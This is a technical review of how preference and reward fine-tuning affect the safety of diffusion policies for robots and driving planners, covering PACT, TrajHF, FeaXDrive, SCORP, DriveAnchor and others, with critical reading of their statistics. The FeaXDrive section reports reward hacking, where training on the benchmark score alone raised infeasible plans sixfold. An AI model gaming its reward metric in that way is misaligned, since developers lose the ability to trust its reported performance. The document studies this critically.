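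The study compared ordinary imitation of the preferred demonstrations with four preference losses. Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO work as they do for images. Diffusion-RPO compares each preferred demonstration with all the rejected ones in the batch, giving more weight to pairs whose camera images look alike. The new method, RKO, applies that weighting to KTO's single-sample loss, so training concentrates on moments when the two folding styles are easy to confuse. Each run was scored out of 1, with partial credit for each correct pick or place, and each policy had 10 runs per task. The averages over the nine combinations of garment and style are as follows.

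| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of preferred demonstrations | 0.56 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.55 |
| Diffusion-RPO | 0.61 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.69 |

RKO scored higher than imitation on all nine tasks, but Diffusion-DPO scored lower on four of them, so Moletta and colleagues' conclusion that preference methods consistently beat imitation does not hold for Diffusion-DPO. Scores also varied a great deal between runs. In a Bayesian test that counted a score of 0.75 as success, the probability that RKO is better than imitation was 87% for trousers and 70% for sleeves.

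The folding study and most of the FDPP experiments did not measure safety. A folding run ended if an arm hit the sponge-covered table, and the robot lost the points for its remaining steps, but the researchers did not report how often this happened. Kim and colleagues list the folding study among methods for making a policy's actions safer, but by their own standard, alignment is evidence of safety only when a study links it to fewer hazards. The folding study measured fit to a preferred style, as did the work by Ng and colleagues, who fitted gait preferences with an embedding.

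### Physical costs instead of preferences

*PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes pretrained policies for two-armed robots directly on physical hazards. Its training signal comes from three cost functions taken from earlier work on unsafe two-armed manipulation. It uses no new demonstrations, preference labels or reward for finishing the task.

The poking cost applies when a gripper approaches an object. Let $p$ be the gripper's position, $d$ the direction in which it approaches, and $k$ the point it should grasp. The cost is the squared sideways distance from that point to the line of approach:

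$$c_1 = \lVert (I - dd^\top)(k-p)\rVert^2$$

(The published formula seems to have a misplaced bracket, so this version follows the formula's description.) If the point is 10 cm ahead and 2 cm to the side, the cost is 4 cm². Moving straight forward doesn't change the cost, while moving sideways into line with the point reduces it to zero.

The alignment cost concerns two objects that have to line up, such as a bottle and a cup. Let $l$ be the vector from the cup to the mouth of the bottle, $z$ the cup's upright axis, $h$ the right height for pouring, and $w$ a weight:

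$$c_2 = \lVert (I - zz^\top)\,l\rVert^2 + w\,(z^\top l - h)^2$$

The first term penalises a bottle that is off to one side, and the second penalises one that is too high or too low. The rotation cost is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the gripper's upward direction and the nearest direction that suits the object. It is 0 when the two directions match and 0.5 when they are 60° apart.

All three costs are differentiable. The policy outputs joint angles, a standard geometric formula turns these into gripper positions, and the gradient shows how each joint should move to lower the cost.

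PACT looks for the policy that stays closest to the original while keeping each hazard's average cost below a limit. It attaches a multiplier $\lambda_k$ to each cost $c_k(s,a)$, where $s$ is the robot's situation and $a$ is its action. For given multipliers, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the usual exponential form, with $-\sum_k\lambda_k c_k(s,a)$ in place of $r/\beta$.

PACT fixes its multipliers in advance, so the cost limits are constants with no effect on training. Its objective is therefore an ordinary weighted penalty, which does not rule out any action. A true constrained method would raise each multiplier during training until the average cost met its limit.

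### Teaching the denoiser to avoid costs

One could sample from $\pi^*$ by guidance, correcting the denoiser at every step with the gradient of the costs. But the costs depend on exact object positions, which a working robot usually doesn't have. PACT therefore uses the guided denoiser only as a teacher. With $\sigma_t$ as the amount of noise in the action $a_t$, and $\hat a_0$ as the clean action predicted from it in one jump, the teacher's noise prediction is

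$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(a_t, s, t) + \sigma_t\sum_k\lambda_k\nabla_{a_t} c_k(s,\hat a_0)$$

The sampler subtracts predicted noise, so the added term moves the action towards lower cost. The published equations are inconsistent about the power of $\sigma_t$, which affects the strength of this push at each noise level. The student policy generates its own runs, and PACT adds noise to the actions in those runs and trains the student to match the teacher's prediction, using a squared-error loss. After training, the student runs on its ordinary camera input, with no extra sensors or computation.

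The teacher applies the cost only at the last 3% of noise levels and repeats the old prediction at the rest. As with DPPO, changing only the late steps is enough. One-jump predictions are less reliable at higher noise levels, and success and safety often fell when Wu and colleagues extended the correction to 10% of the noise levels or more.

Training directly towards this teacher cut the policy's success rate to nearly zero on the two tasks for which Wu and colleagues plotted it. The costs contain no reward for finishing the task, so once the policy has drifted into situations it can't handle, nothing in the training corrects it. The policy can also avoid dropping a bottle by never picking it up.

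PACT prevents this by raising the strength of the costs gradually, from 0 to 1 in equal steps over $N$ rounds. Each round's teacher is the previous round's policy plus a small correction. Suppose one grasp has a weighted cost of 3 and another has a cost of 0. Direct training has to shift the odds between them by a factor of $e^3$, about 20, all at once. With 20 rounds, each round shifts the odds by a factor of only $e^{0.15}$, about 1.16. These shifts multiply to $e^3$, so the final optimum is the same, but the policy trains in the new situations along the way.

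Wu and colleagues proved that, in each round, the policy's average KL divergence from its predecessor is at most the increase in strength times the range of the weighted cost, which would be $0.05\times 3 = 0.15$ here. They also state that the average cost never rises from one round to the next, but their proof compares the old and new policies in the situations the old policy reaches, while the theorem is about the situations the new policy reaches. These differ because a robot's actions change which situations it meets next, so the proof doesn't rule out a rise in cost in a real task.

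### Results in simulation

Wu and colleagues applied PACT to four policies on seven two-armed tasks, including picking up bottles, handing over an apple and stacking blocks. The policies were Diffusion Policy, which works from camera images; DP3, which works from 3D point clouds; and RDT-1B and $\pi_{0.5}$, two large policies pretrained on many tasks. They counted a run as safe only if none of the listed hazards occurred.

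| Policy | Success before | Success after | Safe runs before | Safe runs after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| DP3 | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

Success and safety improved for every policy on every task. Averaged over the four policies, success rose by 23 percentage points and the share of safe runs by 21 points. The paper's abstract gives larger figures, 30.7% and 31.0%, probably because they also reflect the real-robot tests. DP3 gained the least, which Wu and colleagues attribute to missing basic skills that a penalty on unsafe movements can't supply.

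The safety penalty raises success, even though nothing in the training rewards it, because these costs mostly measure precision. A gripper that comes in straight is less likely to knock the bottle over and more likely to grasp it. FDPP's forbidden area had no such connection with the task, and success went down there. PACT's results therefore show that safety and performance can improve together when the hazards also cause failure, but they don't show what happens when a safe action is slower or less effective.

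The risk remained large after training, with at least one hazard in 35% to 59% of simulated runs. The worst results came from tasks with little room for error. On block stacking, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 92% of runs after PACT, but only 30% of its runs were safe, up from 25%. In at least 62% of runs, it therefore stacked the blocks correctly but committed a safety violation along the way, which a developer who looked only at success would miss.

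### Does the safety score repeat the training costs?

If the test had measured the same quantities as the training costs, the improvement would show only that the optimisation worked. The appendix shows that this is mostly not the case. The safety score counts three kinds of event:

- poking, meaning unexpected contact between the fingers and an object outside the intended grasp
- falling, meaning that an object drops freely by more than 5 cm
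- toppling, meaning that an object tilts by more than 60° while no gripper holds it

Only poking has a close counterpart among the training costs, and that cost measures a distance while the test counts contacts. The training never directly penalised falling or toppling. On three of the seven tasks, the poking cost was the only one used, and the share of safe runs still rose.

This makes the result more convincing, but Wu and colleagues don't report the three events separately. Most of the improvement could come from fewer stray touches, with little change in dropped objects. The score also counts a light brush with a fingertip and a falling bottle as equally unsafe. It doesn't include force, so a gripper that crushed an egg without poking or dropping it would be scored as safe.

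### Comparison with other training methods

Wu and colleagues compared PACT with other ways of using the same costs on one base policy, Diffusion Policy. The figures here are averages over four of the tasks.

| Method | Success | Safe runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 58% | 36% |
| PPO, a policy gradient | 68% | 42% |
| DIPO, which improves finished actions along the cost gradient and imitates them | 69% | 44% |
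| Online PLD, which imitates runs that the guided teacher completes | 72% | 49% |
| Imitation of runs by the guided teacher | 73% | 63% |
| PACT | 86% | 71% |

PACT had the highest average on both measures and converged more than five times as fast as the reinforcement learning methods. PPO and DIPO received the safety costs as their only reward, so the comparison doesn't show how they would perform if they were also rewarded for finishing the task. The main comparison omits three other methods, which collapsed.

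The strongest and simplest alternative to PACT imitates 1,000 runs collected with the guided teacher. This gave 63% safe runs, and on block stacking it was safer than PACT (59% against 48%). Its data come from the same cost gradients that PACT uses, so the guidance seems to provide much of the safety, while PACT's repeated training on its own runs adds further gains, especially in task success.

The remaining experiments tested how carefully one has to tune the method. Multipliers five or ten times too large made the policy collapse on most tasks, and multipliers ten times too small had little effect. Errors of up to about 2 cm in the object positions did little harm. Wu and colleagues describe the method as fairly insensitive to the amount of data and the number of updates per round, but the results for handing over an apple contradict this. After five rounds, the success rate on that task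 was 75% with the default settings, but 47% with half as many runs per round and 45% with twice as many updates, both below the untrained policy's 63%.

### Eggs, nails and a graphics card

The real-robot tests used a different base policy, which Wu and colleagues trained from scratch on 200 demonstrations per task.

| Task | Costs in training | Main hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move an egg from a plate to a tray | Poking | Cracking the egg |
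| Press a nail into putty with a gripper finger | Alignment | Tilting the nail or hitting other surfaces |
| Pour from a bottle into a cup | Poking and alignment | Spilling or knocking over the bottle |
| Place a heat sink on a graphics card | All three | Damaging the components |

Cameras and several vision models estimated the object positions during training, and GPT-4o chose which cost functions to apply at each stage of a task. Across 25 trials per task, the share of safe runs rose by an average of 36 percentage points and task progress by 37. The largest gain was on the heat sink task, where the part has to fit its mounting holes to within millimetres.

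The results on real hardware are encouraging, but the tests were milder than the task names suggest. The bottle had its cap on, so no water could spill, and a pour counted as safe if the bottle was above the cup. People labelled the hazards by watching the runs, and Wu and colleagues don't say whether the labellers knew which policy was running. With 25 trials, a policy that is safe 60% of the time could easily score anywhere from 40% to 80%.

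Training on a real robot is also risky. The settings list eight rounds of 40 runs, so the robot made about 320 attempts per task with a policy not yet known to be safe. That is acceptable when the robot is handling eggs and putty, but not when a person is within reach. Wu and colleagues recommend treating alignment as "a risk-reduction mechanism rather than a formal safety guarantee". They say the method covers geometry and movement, and leave force-sensitive contact to future work.

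### Navigation with a collision penalty

To be safe, a robot that drives or walks through a building must avoid collisions. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned NavDP, a pretrained diffusion model that turns camera images into a path of 24 points. At each moment the model proposes 16 paths, and GRPO compares their rewards. The method scores the paths on a map made from the current depth image instead of driving them, so it can penalise a bad path without causing a collision, but it doesn't penalise paths for hitting obstacles that the depth camera misses.

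The reward is a weighted sum. A path earns 10 points for ending at the goal and 3 for each metre of progress. It loses 5 points times the share of its points that lie inside an obstacle, and 1 point times the share inside a slightly enlarged version of the obstacle. Rough or wandering paths also receive small penalties. Progress can therefore outweigh a collision. A path that clips a chair leg with 2 of its 24 points loses 0.5 points, which is what 17 cm of progress earns. If going round the chair reduces progress by more than 17 cm, the path through it scores higher.

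Sheng and colleagues' fine-tuning raised success in unfamiliar simulated homes from 52.0% to 58.7%, compared with 52.7% for DPPO. They trained only the top 5 of 16 layers and the output layer, about 7% of the weights. Training the whole model left success at 52.0%, and the results varied much more between runs. They used no KL penalty and report that leaving it out improved performance. Freezing the other layers partly replaces the penalty by limiting how much fine-tuning can change the model.

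They also say that the robot collided less often, but they don't report collision rates. Success in simulation means coming within 1.5 metres of the goal, so a robot that scraped a cabinet on the way could still succeed. The best evidence on collisions comes from a four-legged robot in a corridor and an office, where any collision ended the trial as a failure. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the original in 10 of 20. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time, so the trials suggest an improvement but can't establish one.

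### Filters that check each action

A run-time filter leaves the policy alone and checks its actions just before the robot executes them. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows an action only if

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that satisfies this. Suppose that $h$ is the distance between a gripper and a table, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. At 10 cm the gripper may approach at up to 10 cm per second, and at 2 cm at only 2 cm per second. It can come as close as it likes but never reach the table, no matter what the policy proposes.

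No amount of penalised training provides that kind of guarantee. But Kim and colleagues stress that such proofs hold only within the stated model. If the camera places the table 3 cm too low, the filter will let the gripper hit it. Someone also has to write down $h$, which is easy for a flat table and hard for the right way to hold an egg. And a filter can block a bad action without supplying a good one, so the robot may get stuck or end up in a situation that was not in its policy's training data.

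The survey distinguishes three strengths of evidence: formal proofs, statistical bounds on the probability of failure, and observed results in particular tests. PACT and the navigation study provide observed results. Kim and colleagues conclude that the evidence for safety built into the policy itself is still limited, and that formal support is weak for long tasks with a lot of contact, where filters are also hardest to apply.

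Wu and colleagues compared PACT with one run-time method, JM2D. On the same four tasks, JM2D raised the average share of safe runs from 36% to 50%, and PACT raised it to 71%. On block stacking, only 27% of runs were safe with JM2D, against 24% with no safeguard. Training can therefore prevent hazards that a run-time correction misses. The comparison is weaker evidence about filters in general, because it covers a single method and the score counts events, such as toppling, that a filter may not have been built to prevent.

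PACT's other advantage is that it adds nothing at run time. Diffusion Policy takes 456 milliseconds to generate a chunk both before and after alignment, whereas a filter needs current object positions and time to check them. But a filter can take on a new rule without retraining. If someone puts a vase on the table, a developer can add its position to the filter at once, while the aligned policy has learned to avoid only the hazards in its training.

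The two approaches can be combined. If a filter stopped nine out of ten hazardous runs under either policy, hazards would remain in 5.9% of the original Diffusion Policy's runs and 3.5% of the aligned policy's. The filter would also intervene less often with the aligned policy. Wu and colleagues tested PACT and JM2D separately, so it is unknown whether filters catch the hazards that remain after alignment as easily as others.

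## Does alignment make driving planners safer?

A diffusion planner for driving starts with a random trajectory and denoises it into a plan for the next few seconds. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren et al., 2025) presents a typical example, TrajHF, which outputs eight positions covering four seconds after ten denoising steps. It conditions on a front camera image, laser scans and the car's recent movement. Different starting noise can lead to different plans, such as following or overtaking a cyclist, so the planner draws many candidates and a separate selector filters them. A car normally drives only the first part of a plan before the planner makes a new one.

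Developers first train the planner on recordings of human drivers. The denoising loss is a squared error, so it depends on how far a plan is from the human's path, not on what lies between them. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out two problems with this. First, a small deviation can be dangerous. A plan that passes 30 cm too close to a parked car has a squared error of 0.09, while one that lags 2 metres behind the human on an empty road has an error of 4. Second, the loss is symmetric. If the human stopped 1 metre behind a van, a plan that stops 2 metres behind it has the same error as one that touches its bumper.

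### From replayed recordings to real roads

Researchers test planners in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

| Test | What the car does | What other road users do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replayed recording | Nothing; the test measures the plan's distance from the human's path | Repeat the recording |
| Single plan in simulation (NAVSIM) | Follows one four-second plan | Repeat the recording |
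| Non-reactive closed loop | Drives, and plans again from wherever it ends up | Repeat the recording |
| Reactive closed loop | Drives and plans again | Respond, according to a model of drivers |
| Real road | Drives and plans again | Respond as real people do |

Many papers label NAVSIM results "closed-loop", although the planner never has to deal with the consequences of its own driving.

This difference can reverse a result. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) starts with a released planner that succeeded in 82.2% of 180 closed-loop events. Reinforcement learning with a reward for single trajectories lowered its success rate to 62.6%. When training also updated the car's own position after each plan, the rate rose to 84.8%. With an extra round of imitation first, the rates were 78.1% and 95.2%, respectively. The paper attributes the gap to small offsets, which do little harm in one plan but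 are repeated in closed loop every time the car plans again.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found a similar mismatch for the diffusion planner DiffusionDrive. Training on one set of extra scenes gave the planner its best collision rate on replayed recordings, but its collision rate in a closed-loop crash test rose from 37.5% to 38.8%. Training on scenes aimed at the planner's weaknesses cut the closed-loop rate to 19.2%. Both results come from additional training data, not preference alignment, but they show how large an improvement can be.

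### When people ask for aggressive driving

Li and colleagues tried to make a planner drive in an "aggressive" style. They built a dataset of 4,489 aggressive driving clips from records of human drivers taking over from an automated system, which came with labels such as "too conservative". A generated plan gets a higher reward the closer it is to what the aggressive driver did, both on average over the whole path and at its end point. The planner learns from this reward by GRPO, with eight plans per scene. The human feedback therefore determines which recordings the planner copies, and nobody ranks the planner's own outputs during training.

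The method worked as intended. Five professional annotators, who did not know which planner had produced which plan, compared plans for 199 clips in which the original planner had strayed far from the desired style. They judged the fine-tuned planner at least as good as the original 75.2% of the time, compared with 65.3% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data. These scores include ties, so a planner identical to the original would score 100%. The annotators still preferred the original to the fine-tuned planner in about a quarter of the comparisons.

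In one example, cyclists or pedestrians and a parked vehicle are ahead of the car, and another vehicle is in the oncoming lane. The original planner mostly stays behind the people on the road, while the fine-tuned one moves into the oncoming lane to pass them. A passenger might not consider this an improvement, though an annotator looking for aggressive driving would.

Li and colleagues say that TrajHF maintains safety and feasibility constraints, but the reward has no term for collisions or for leaving the road. Instead, a behaviour-cloning loss encourages the fine-tuned planner to keep reproducing the original planner's denoising paths, and the selector rejects unsuitable plans at run time. The loss seems to have had little effect at the weight they chose. Removing it changed the average distance from the aggressive driver's path only from 1.124 to 1.130, and the diversity score from 0.255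 to 0.249. The loss also preserves the original planner's behaviour whether or not that behaviour is safe.

The paper also reports a NAVSIM score of 94.0, close to the human drivers' 94.8. This result appears to come from a planner without the preference training. That planner was not pretrained on the company's driving data, and it selected each plan from 100 candidates. Li and colleagues give no collision figures for the aggressive planner, so the experiment doesn't show whether it crashes more often than the original.

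TrajHF is good evidence that human feedback can change how a planner drives, but not that it makes the planner safer, and there is no reason to expect it would. Preference training makes driving safer only if the people giving feedback want safer driving and can recognise it in a plan.

### Training on the NAVSIM score

Other developers use safety rules as the reward. *ReCogDrive* (2025) attaches a diffusion planner to a vision-language model that interprets the camera images. After imitation training, the planner samples a group of trajectories for each scene, NAVSIM's simulator scores them, and GRPO updates the denoising steps using that score as the reward.

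*FeaXDrive* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar planner and adds a reward for trajectories that a car can physically follow. The table shows both planners before and after reinforcement learning, with all subscores out of 100.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReCogDrive, imitation only | 86.8 | 98.3 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 81.1 |
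| ReCogDrive, after GRPO | 89.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 83.5 |
| FeaXDrive, imitation only | 88.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 93.6 | 83.3 |
| FeaXDrive, after GRPO | 90.0 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 94.7 | 84.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised the total score of both planners and kept them on the road more often. ReCogDrive left the drivable area in 2.2% of scenes instead of 4.9%, which is a safety gain within the simulation. But the collision subscore barely changed. The counts in *FeaXDrive* imply about 12,000 test plans, so a change of 0.1 points is about 12 plans, no more than chance would produce. *ReCogDrive* says its training produces safer driving, but the table doesn't support that for collisions.

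ReCogDrive also needed the right amount of imitation during reinforcement learning. With a weight of 0.001 on the behaviour-cloning loss, training collapsed and the score fell to 85.9, below its starting value. A weight of 0.01 gave the best result, while 0.1 limited the score to 88.6.

### Can the car follow the plan?

A plan can stay on the road, avoid every other vehicle and still require a turn that no car can make. FeaXDrive sets a limit on curvature that depends on the speed $v$:

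$$\kappa_{\max} = \min\left(0.166,\; \frac{6}{v^2}\right)$$

The first number corresponds to a turning radius of 6 metres, the tightest that NAVSIM's recording vehicle can make. The second limits sideways acceleration to 6 m/s², close to the limit of normal tyres. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), the steering sets the limit. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the acceleration limit takes over, and the car can't turn with a radius below about 37 metres.

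FeaXDrive encourages feasible trajectories at three stages. During imitation training, the denoiser predicts the clean trajectory instead of the noise, and a penalty applies wherever its curvature exceeds the limit. During sampling, guidance checks the four corners of the car against a detailed road map and pushes the plan back if a corner is off the road or too close to the edge. During reinforcement learning, the reward combines the NAVSIM score with a term for respecting the curvature limit.

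| Version | NAVSIM score | Left the drivable area | Broke the curvature limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise-predicting baseline | 85.32 | 6.16% | 11.36% |
| Predicts the clean trajectory | 86.56 | 5.42% | 7.51% |
| With the curvature penalty | 86.57 | 5.06% | 0.13% |
| With road guidance as well | 88.75 | 2.54% | 0.88% |
| Then GRPO on the NAVSIM score alone | 90.56 | 1.72% | 5.79% |
| Then GRPO with the feasibility term instead | 90.00 | 1.69% | 2.40% |

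The fifth row is a clear case of reward hacking. Training on the benchmark score alone produced the highest score but also more than six times as many infeasible plans. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they reproduced ReCogDrive, whose violation rate rose from 8.05% to 15.5% after GRPO. Adding the feasibility term removed most of the increase in infeasible plans and lowered the score by about half a point, but the violation rate was still higher than before reinforcement learning.

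Not all these violations are dangerous. In the baseline, 826 of the 1,380 occurred below 2 m/s, where slight jitter between neighbouring positions can look like a sharp bend. At higher speeds, a car that can't make the turn will leave the planned path and may hit something the plan avoided.

The road guidance contributed much to FeaXDrive's imitation score and halved the rate of leaving the road. But the guidance relies on a detailed map of the drivable area, while ReCogDrive uses only camera images, so a comparison between the two planners partly reflects that extra information. The guidance takes only 20 of the planner's 349 milliseconds, with 16 for preparing the map and 4 for the corrections.

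### Several vehicles in closed loop

*SCORP* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion planner in a simulation where its actions affect what happens next. SCORP plans for all the vehicles in a scene at once, as a central computer might for connected cars. It executes one second of the plan, observes the new situation and plans again. The reward weights collisions at 8, leaving the road at 1 and progress at 4. SCORP places the denoising steps inside a longer series of driving decisions, as DPPO does for robot actions. It also adds a KL penalty.

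GRPO was unstable here because it amplifies tiny differences in reward, which are common in easy scenes where every vehicle is nearly stationary. SCORP discards a group when the standard deviation of its rewards is 0.03 or less, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation when it is between 0.03 and 0.06. Without these rules, training collapsed after about half a million of the planned 10 million steps.

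Bai and colleagues compared several kinds of further training on recorded traffic situations from Waymo's public dataset. The ranges are standard deviations over repeated tests.

| Training | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Average speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained only | 2.04 ± 0.11% | 1.68 ± 0.10% | 8.36 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.01 ± 0.07% | 1.64 ± 0.06% | 8.37 |
| DPO | 1.97 ± 0.13% | 1.58 ± 0.09% | 8.15 |
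| Offline reinforcement learning | 2.18 ± 0.09% | 1.82 ± 0.14% | 8.98 |
| SCORP (online) | 1.89 ± 0.12% | 1.36 ± 0.08% | 8.61 |

SCORP's off-road rate fell by about a fifth, well beyond the variation between tests. Its collision rate fell by 0.15 percentage points, only slightly more than one standard deviation, so that improvement is much less certain. Bai and colleagues write that all the methods improve on the pretrained planner to some extent, but offline reinforcement learning, which never interacts with the simulation, improved the vehicles' speed and made them crash more.

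Bai and colleagues got the lowest collision rate by training on the full mixture of easy and hard scenes. When they trained only on the planner's failures, the 2,504 scenes with a collision or off-road event, the collision rate rose to 2.18% and the off-road rate to 1.99%, both worse than with no further training.

SCORP was evaluated on a harder kind of test than NAVSIM, but the traffic was unusually cooperative because the same model plans for every vehicle. When one car pulls out, the plans for the others can allow for it, a kind of coordination that human drivers would not provide.

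### Learning from near misses

DriveDPO, which is not a diffusion model, directly addresses the weakness of imitation. It assigns a probability to each trajectory in a fixed set, which Shang and colleagues obtained by clustering human driving, and chooses from that set. The DPO loss can therefore use exact probabilities, without the approximations in Diffusion-DPO.

Training first combines closeness to the human's path with the NAVSIM score. For each trajectory $a$, the target probability is

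$$p(a) \propto \mathrm{Sim}(a)^{w_1}\,\mathrm{PDMS}(a)^{w_2}$$

Suppose three trajectories have similarities to the human's trajectory of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and NAVSIM scores of 0, 0.9 and 0.45. The first is the most similar but scores 0 because it leads to a collision. With both weights at 1, the products are 0, 0.27 and 0.09, so the targets are 0%, 75% and 25%.

The second stage applies DPO to pairs of trajectories drawn from the planner. The winner is the one with the best combined score. For the loser, Shang and colleagues pick the plan with a low safety score that is closest to the human's path or, alternatively, to the winner. The pair then contrasts a safe plan with a dangerous one that looks almost the same, a distinction the imitation loss doesn't capture. Using the worst plan as the loser would be less useful, because the planner learns little from a plan that drives into a wall.

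DriveDPO scored 90.0 on NAVSIM, 1.9 points above the best imitation planner and 2.0 above the best planner trained to predict rule scores. These margins are over other teams' planners, so they include the effect of DriveDPO's first training stage, not just DPO.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, train their planner, EMPlan, on trajectories individually labeled good or bad instead of on pairs. EMPlan isn't a diffusion model either. It adjusts 256 fixed trajectories in a single pass and picks the best, which takes 21 milliseconds. An offline evaluator scores the trajectories on similarity to the human driver's path and on NAVSIM's rules. Among the quarter closest to that path, trajectories scoring above one threshold count as good and those below a second, lower threshold count as bad. Those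 in between set the baseline for KTO, the method that learns from the individual labels. Every good or bad trajectory can contribute to training, even in a scene with no suitable pair.

Fine-tuning raised EMPlan's NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6. Part of this gain may come from an additional loss that trains the planner to predict the reward. KTO reached only 89.0 with a different additional loss, and the paper reports no run with the reward loss alone. The experiment shows that unpaired marks can work for driving, but not how much they contributed to the gain.

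### How much does the reward stage add?

*DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a single reward stage. It describes a flow matching planner from the Chinese company Meituan. The planner starts from recorded trajectories instead of pure noise, and an extra module moves them towards the desired route before the denoiser refines them.

The reward in the main experiments is the number of the first point at which the plan hits a static obstacle or the edge of the road, from 0 to 79, or 81 if it hits nothing. This reward has no useful gradient, and a deterministic flow has no step probabilities, so the method estimates a direction from small changes to the plan. Let $a$ be the current plan, $u_j$ the direction from it towards a similar recorded trajectory, $z_j$ a random number and $\sigma$ the typical distance to such trajectories. The update direction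 is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[R(a+\sigma z_j u_j) - R(a)\big]\,z_j u_j$$

If the plan hits a kerb at point 30 and a slightly altered version hits it at point 50, the difference of 20 pushes the plan toward the altered version. Policy gradients use the same idea of multiplying reward by noise, which is applied here to finished trajectories.

On 10,000 internal scenes, alignment reduced the share of generated candidates that hit something static within eight seconds from 56.5% to 7.2%. The effect on driving in simulation was much smaller. The next table shows scores out of 100 on nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark, for 393 combinations of scenario and traffic type.

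| | Ordinary, replayed traffic | Ordinary, reactive traffic | Hard, replayed traffic | Hard, reactive traffic | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the reward stage | 84.89 | 82.14 | 64.01 | 65.95 | 74.27 |
| After the reward stage | 83.11 | 81.98 | 66.90 | 66.89 | 74.74 |

The mean rose by 0.47 points. The planner improved on hard scenarios and got slightly worse on ordinary ones, which are presumably more common on the road.

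Yan and colleagues also applied the reward stage to Diffusion Planner, an existing model with a higher score. Its score rose by about a quarter of a point on the 393 matched cases. Including the other seven episodes reduced the gain to 0.01 points (from 78.74 to 78.75), so it is too small to rely on.

The company's own closed-loop tests are larger. Of 21,082 cases, DriveAnchor passed 9,441 before the reward stage and 9,656 after it, a net gain of 215, or about 1% of all cases. The planner passed 969 cases it had previously failed and failed 754 it had previously passed. If the training had made no real difference, these two numbers would typically differ by about 40, so the gain is probably not due to chance. But a developer who deploys the update also introduces the new failures, and the net gain doesn't show whether they are more serious than the failures the update fixed.

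The collision rate among candidate plans fell by a factor of eight, but the pass rate rose by only one percentage point, probably for two reasons. A selector already rejects candidates that hit static obstacles, so removing them earlier changes few of the plans the car follows. The reward also covers only static obstacles and road edges, while many failures involve moving traffic or other requirements. The collision rate among raw candidates is therefore a poor measure of how safely the complete system drives.

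### When the reward is also the test

PACT, the method for two-armed robots, used distances and angles for training but counts of contacts and falls for testing. In most of the driving studies, the training and test measures are much more alike.

| Planner | Type | Training signal | Main test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrajHF | Diffusion | Closeness to aggressive drivers | Annotators' judgements of style | 75.2% better or equal |
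| ReCogDrive | Diffusion | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM | 86.8 → 89.6 |
| FeaXDrive | Diffusion | NAVSIM score and curvature | NAVSIM and curvature | 88.7 → 90.0 |
| SCORP | Diffusion, many vehicles | Collisions, road edges, progress | The same hazards, in closed loop | Collisions 2.04% → 1.89% |
| DriveDPO | Fixed trajectories | Pairs built with the NAVSIM score | NAVSIM | 90.0, against 88.1 for the best imitation planner |
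| EMPlan | Adjusted fixed trajectories | Good and bad marks from NAVSIM's rules | NAVSIM | 88.3 → 89.6 |
| DriveAnchor | Flow matching | First collision or road departure | nuPlan, in closed loop | 74.27 → 74.74 |

The test scenes are separate from the training scenes, so these planners have not simply memorised the answers. But a planner trained on NAVSIM's rules can learn faults that those rules miss, and testing it with the same rules can't reveal them. Wang and colleagues found FeaXDrive's curvature problem only because they measured something that the benchmark leaves out.

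*AXE* (2026) describes a planner that can drive through a red light because its training labels don't include traffic lights. The planner chooses from 8,192 fixed trajectories and learns by reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator.

### Rare crashes and missing road data

The overlap matters less for collisions, since a collision is bad whether or not the reward includes it. But collision results are hard to interpret because collisions are rare and the changes are small. ReCogDrive's and FeaXDrive's collision subscores moved by 0.1 points in opposite directions. SCORP's improvement is close to the variation between repeated tests, which doesn't include differences between training runs. DriveAnchor's main internal results come from single training runs, and its nuPlan results come from one sample of scenarios.

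*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) is an example of fuller reporting. It adds a correction layer to existing planners, without preference training. On 220 simulated routes, the driving score rose by 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 17.2). Collisions fell from 117 to 97, or from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. The rate per kilometre matters because a car can seem safe if it stalls before the dangerous part of a route. Even so, these figures imply that each planner drove less than 20 km.

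Simulated collision rates also don't translate into rates on the road. A NAVSIM collision subscore of 98.2 means that at least 1.8% of four-second plans end in an at-fault collision. At that rate, a car on an ordinary drive would crash about every four minutes. The benchmark can help rank planners, but it can't show how often a planner would crash in traffic, where other drivers brake and swerve to avoid collisions.

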